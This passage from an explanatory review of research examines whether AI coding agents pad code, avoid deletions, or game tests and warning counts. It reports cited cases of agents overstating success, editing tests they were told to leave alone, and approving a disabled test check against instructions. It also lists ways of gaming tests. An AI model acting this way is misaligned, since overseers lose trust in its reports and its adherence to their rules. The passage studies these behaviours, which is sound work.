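Verbosity of this kind isn't gaming, because the agents had no score to gain from writing longer code. Training may be partly responsible. Kadam cites research in which models trained on human ratings learned to give longer answers, and other research that found that GRPO is biased towards length, especially in wrong answers, though neither examined code quality. Verbose code can still improve a project's technical-debt ratio, even if neither the agent nor the developer has ever looked at that ratio.

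Agents also seem reluctant to delete code when nobody has asked them to fix anything. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, studied nine large projects in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. At each of more than 6,000 commits, they gave an agent the project as people had left it, told it to take the next step, and compared its changes with what people had actually done.

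| Who made the changes | Definitions added | Modified | Removed | Median size of a modification, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,618 | 6,975 | 4,913 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4,640 | 6,178 | 408 | 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,974 | 4,876 | 618 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,056 | 1,394 | 57 | 103 |

People removed nearly one definition for every two they added, while Claude removed one for every 11 and GPT-5.2 one for every 36. The agents also added much less than people did, and the projects would have grown more slowly with them, so the problem was that they removed too little code, not that they padded it. The agents here always started from a version that people had kept tidy, whereas in SlopCodeBench they had to build on their own earlier code.

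The agents' choices fit the idea that they respond mainly to visible signs of unfinished work. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and fill the gap later. Definitions containing "sorry" made up between 59% and 92% of those the agents modified, depending on the model, but only 19% of those that people modified. The compiler can find each "sorry", but an obsolete definition usually contains nothing that a tool counts, so an agent working from such markers has no cue to delete it. Gyevnár and DeDeo accept that focusing on the markers was a reasonable response to such a vague instruction.

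Ordinary software shows the same difference in deletions, though not in additions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The pull requests by people deleted more lines, touched more files, and added somewhat more lines. In a much smaller sample, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 41 commits by the agent OpenHands deleted fewer lines than 58 by people on the same projects, but added more, with a median of 52 lines against 28. So it is unclear whether agents write more code per change.

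### Passing tests without finishing the task

Coding agents encounter tests more often than any other check. They could game a failing test by deleting it, weakening it, or writing a program that returns the expected answers without computing them. Wynter cites earlier research in which agents did all three.

Most of the code that projects accept doesn't use such tricks. Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories, of which 18,375 had traces of an agent's involvement. Within each repository, they compared pull requests with and without these traces, adjusting for the size of the change.

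| What the pull request does | Odds with an agent, relative to people alone |
|---|---|
| Changes any test code | 1.65 |
| Adds tests | 1.50–1.58 |
| Modifies existing tests | 0.70–0.76 |
| Deletes tests | 0.51–0.77 |

If a person's pull request had a 60% chance of changing test code, odds 1.65 times as high would give a pull request of the same size made with an agent in the same project about a 71% chance. When pull requests are pooled across repositories instead of compared within each one, the difference almost disappears (60.1% against 59.4%), presumably because agents do more of the work in projects that test less. The comparisons of deleted lines and of `any` also pooled pull requests from many projects, so differences between projects could have distorted them too.

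The last figure is well below 1, whereas it would be above 1 if agents were gaming tests by deleting them. The added tests also don't look like padding for a coverage target, because tests from pull requests with an agent were more likely to check a result. However, the study includes only merged pull requests, and reviewers would probably have rejected one that deleted a failing test without good reason.

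Dipongkor and others examined 4,882 pull requests by agents and got a less favourable result. Milanese and colleagues report that when agents changed both code and tests, their tests increased the coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the other tests may still have been useful, since a test can check the result of a line that an earlier test only ran.

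Agents' reports of their own success are less reliable than the tests in merged code. Of 32 reviews of agents' work in *AgentLens* (2026), 13 found claims of success that were overstated or impossible to verify. In one case, an agent claimed success after the project's formatting and build-rule checks had failed. Six reviews found that agents had broken explicit constraints, for example by editing tests they had been told to leave alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) used hidden tests to check the work of four agents in a project with a page of written rules. One agent reported the task complete although its program failed most of the tests. A false report doesn't change any measure by itself, but it could mislead a manager who counts completed tasks.

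Editing a test can be legitimate. In one repair, CodeCureAgent corrected how a program ended its lines, and a test failed because it handled Windows line endings wrongly. The agent corrected the test, and Joos and colleagues agreed with the change. Another repair is harder to judge. The agent added limits to protect a program from zip bombs, small archives that expand enormously when opened. Two tests then exceeded the limit on compression, so the agent raised the limit until they passed. That was right if the tests used ordinary files and the original limit was too strict, but an agent trying only to pass the tests would have done the same.

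Pressure to weaken tests can also come from a colleague. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated software team in which a character called the release owner asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a test that was holding up a release. The model objected that this would leave the program with no tests. The release owner then proposed disabling only the one failing check inside the test, and the model approved that, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests and it had no score to improve. This is a mild case because the check was in fact faulty, and it comes from a single run.

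### Warnings after projects adopted Cursor

If agents gamed warning counts by habit, projects that started using them should report fewer warnings. A paper by He and others, which Kadam and Milanese et al. both summarise, compared the change in GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with the change in similar projects that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences.

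Development sped up a great deal at first, but the gain didn't last. Warnings and code complexity rose substantially and stayed higher. According to Kadam's summary, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* similarly found that a substantial share of the problems AI-written commits introduced were still in the latest version of the code.

Gaming a warning count would have the opposite effect. Agents evidently don't keep warnings down by default, whether by good work or by suppression. Some of the increase may come from there being more code. The result is also weak evidence about projects where a gate blocks every change with a new warning, because neither summary mentions such a gate or a target for warnings. An agent that ignores warnings when nothing depends on them might well suppress them when it can't finish otherwise.

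More warnings don't necessarily mean more bugs, either. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* examined who had made the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Each of three agents had made that commit only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This is some evidence that agents' code isn't especially faulty, but it leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, and people may give agents the files where bugs are least likely.
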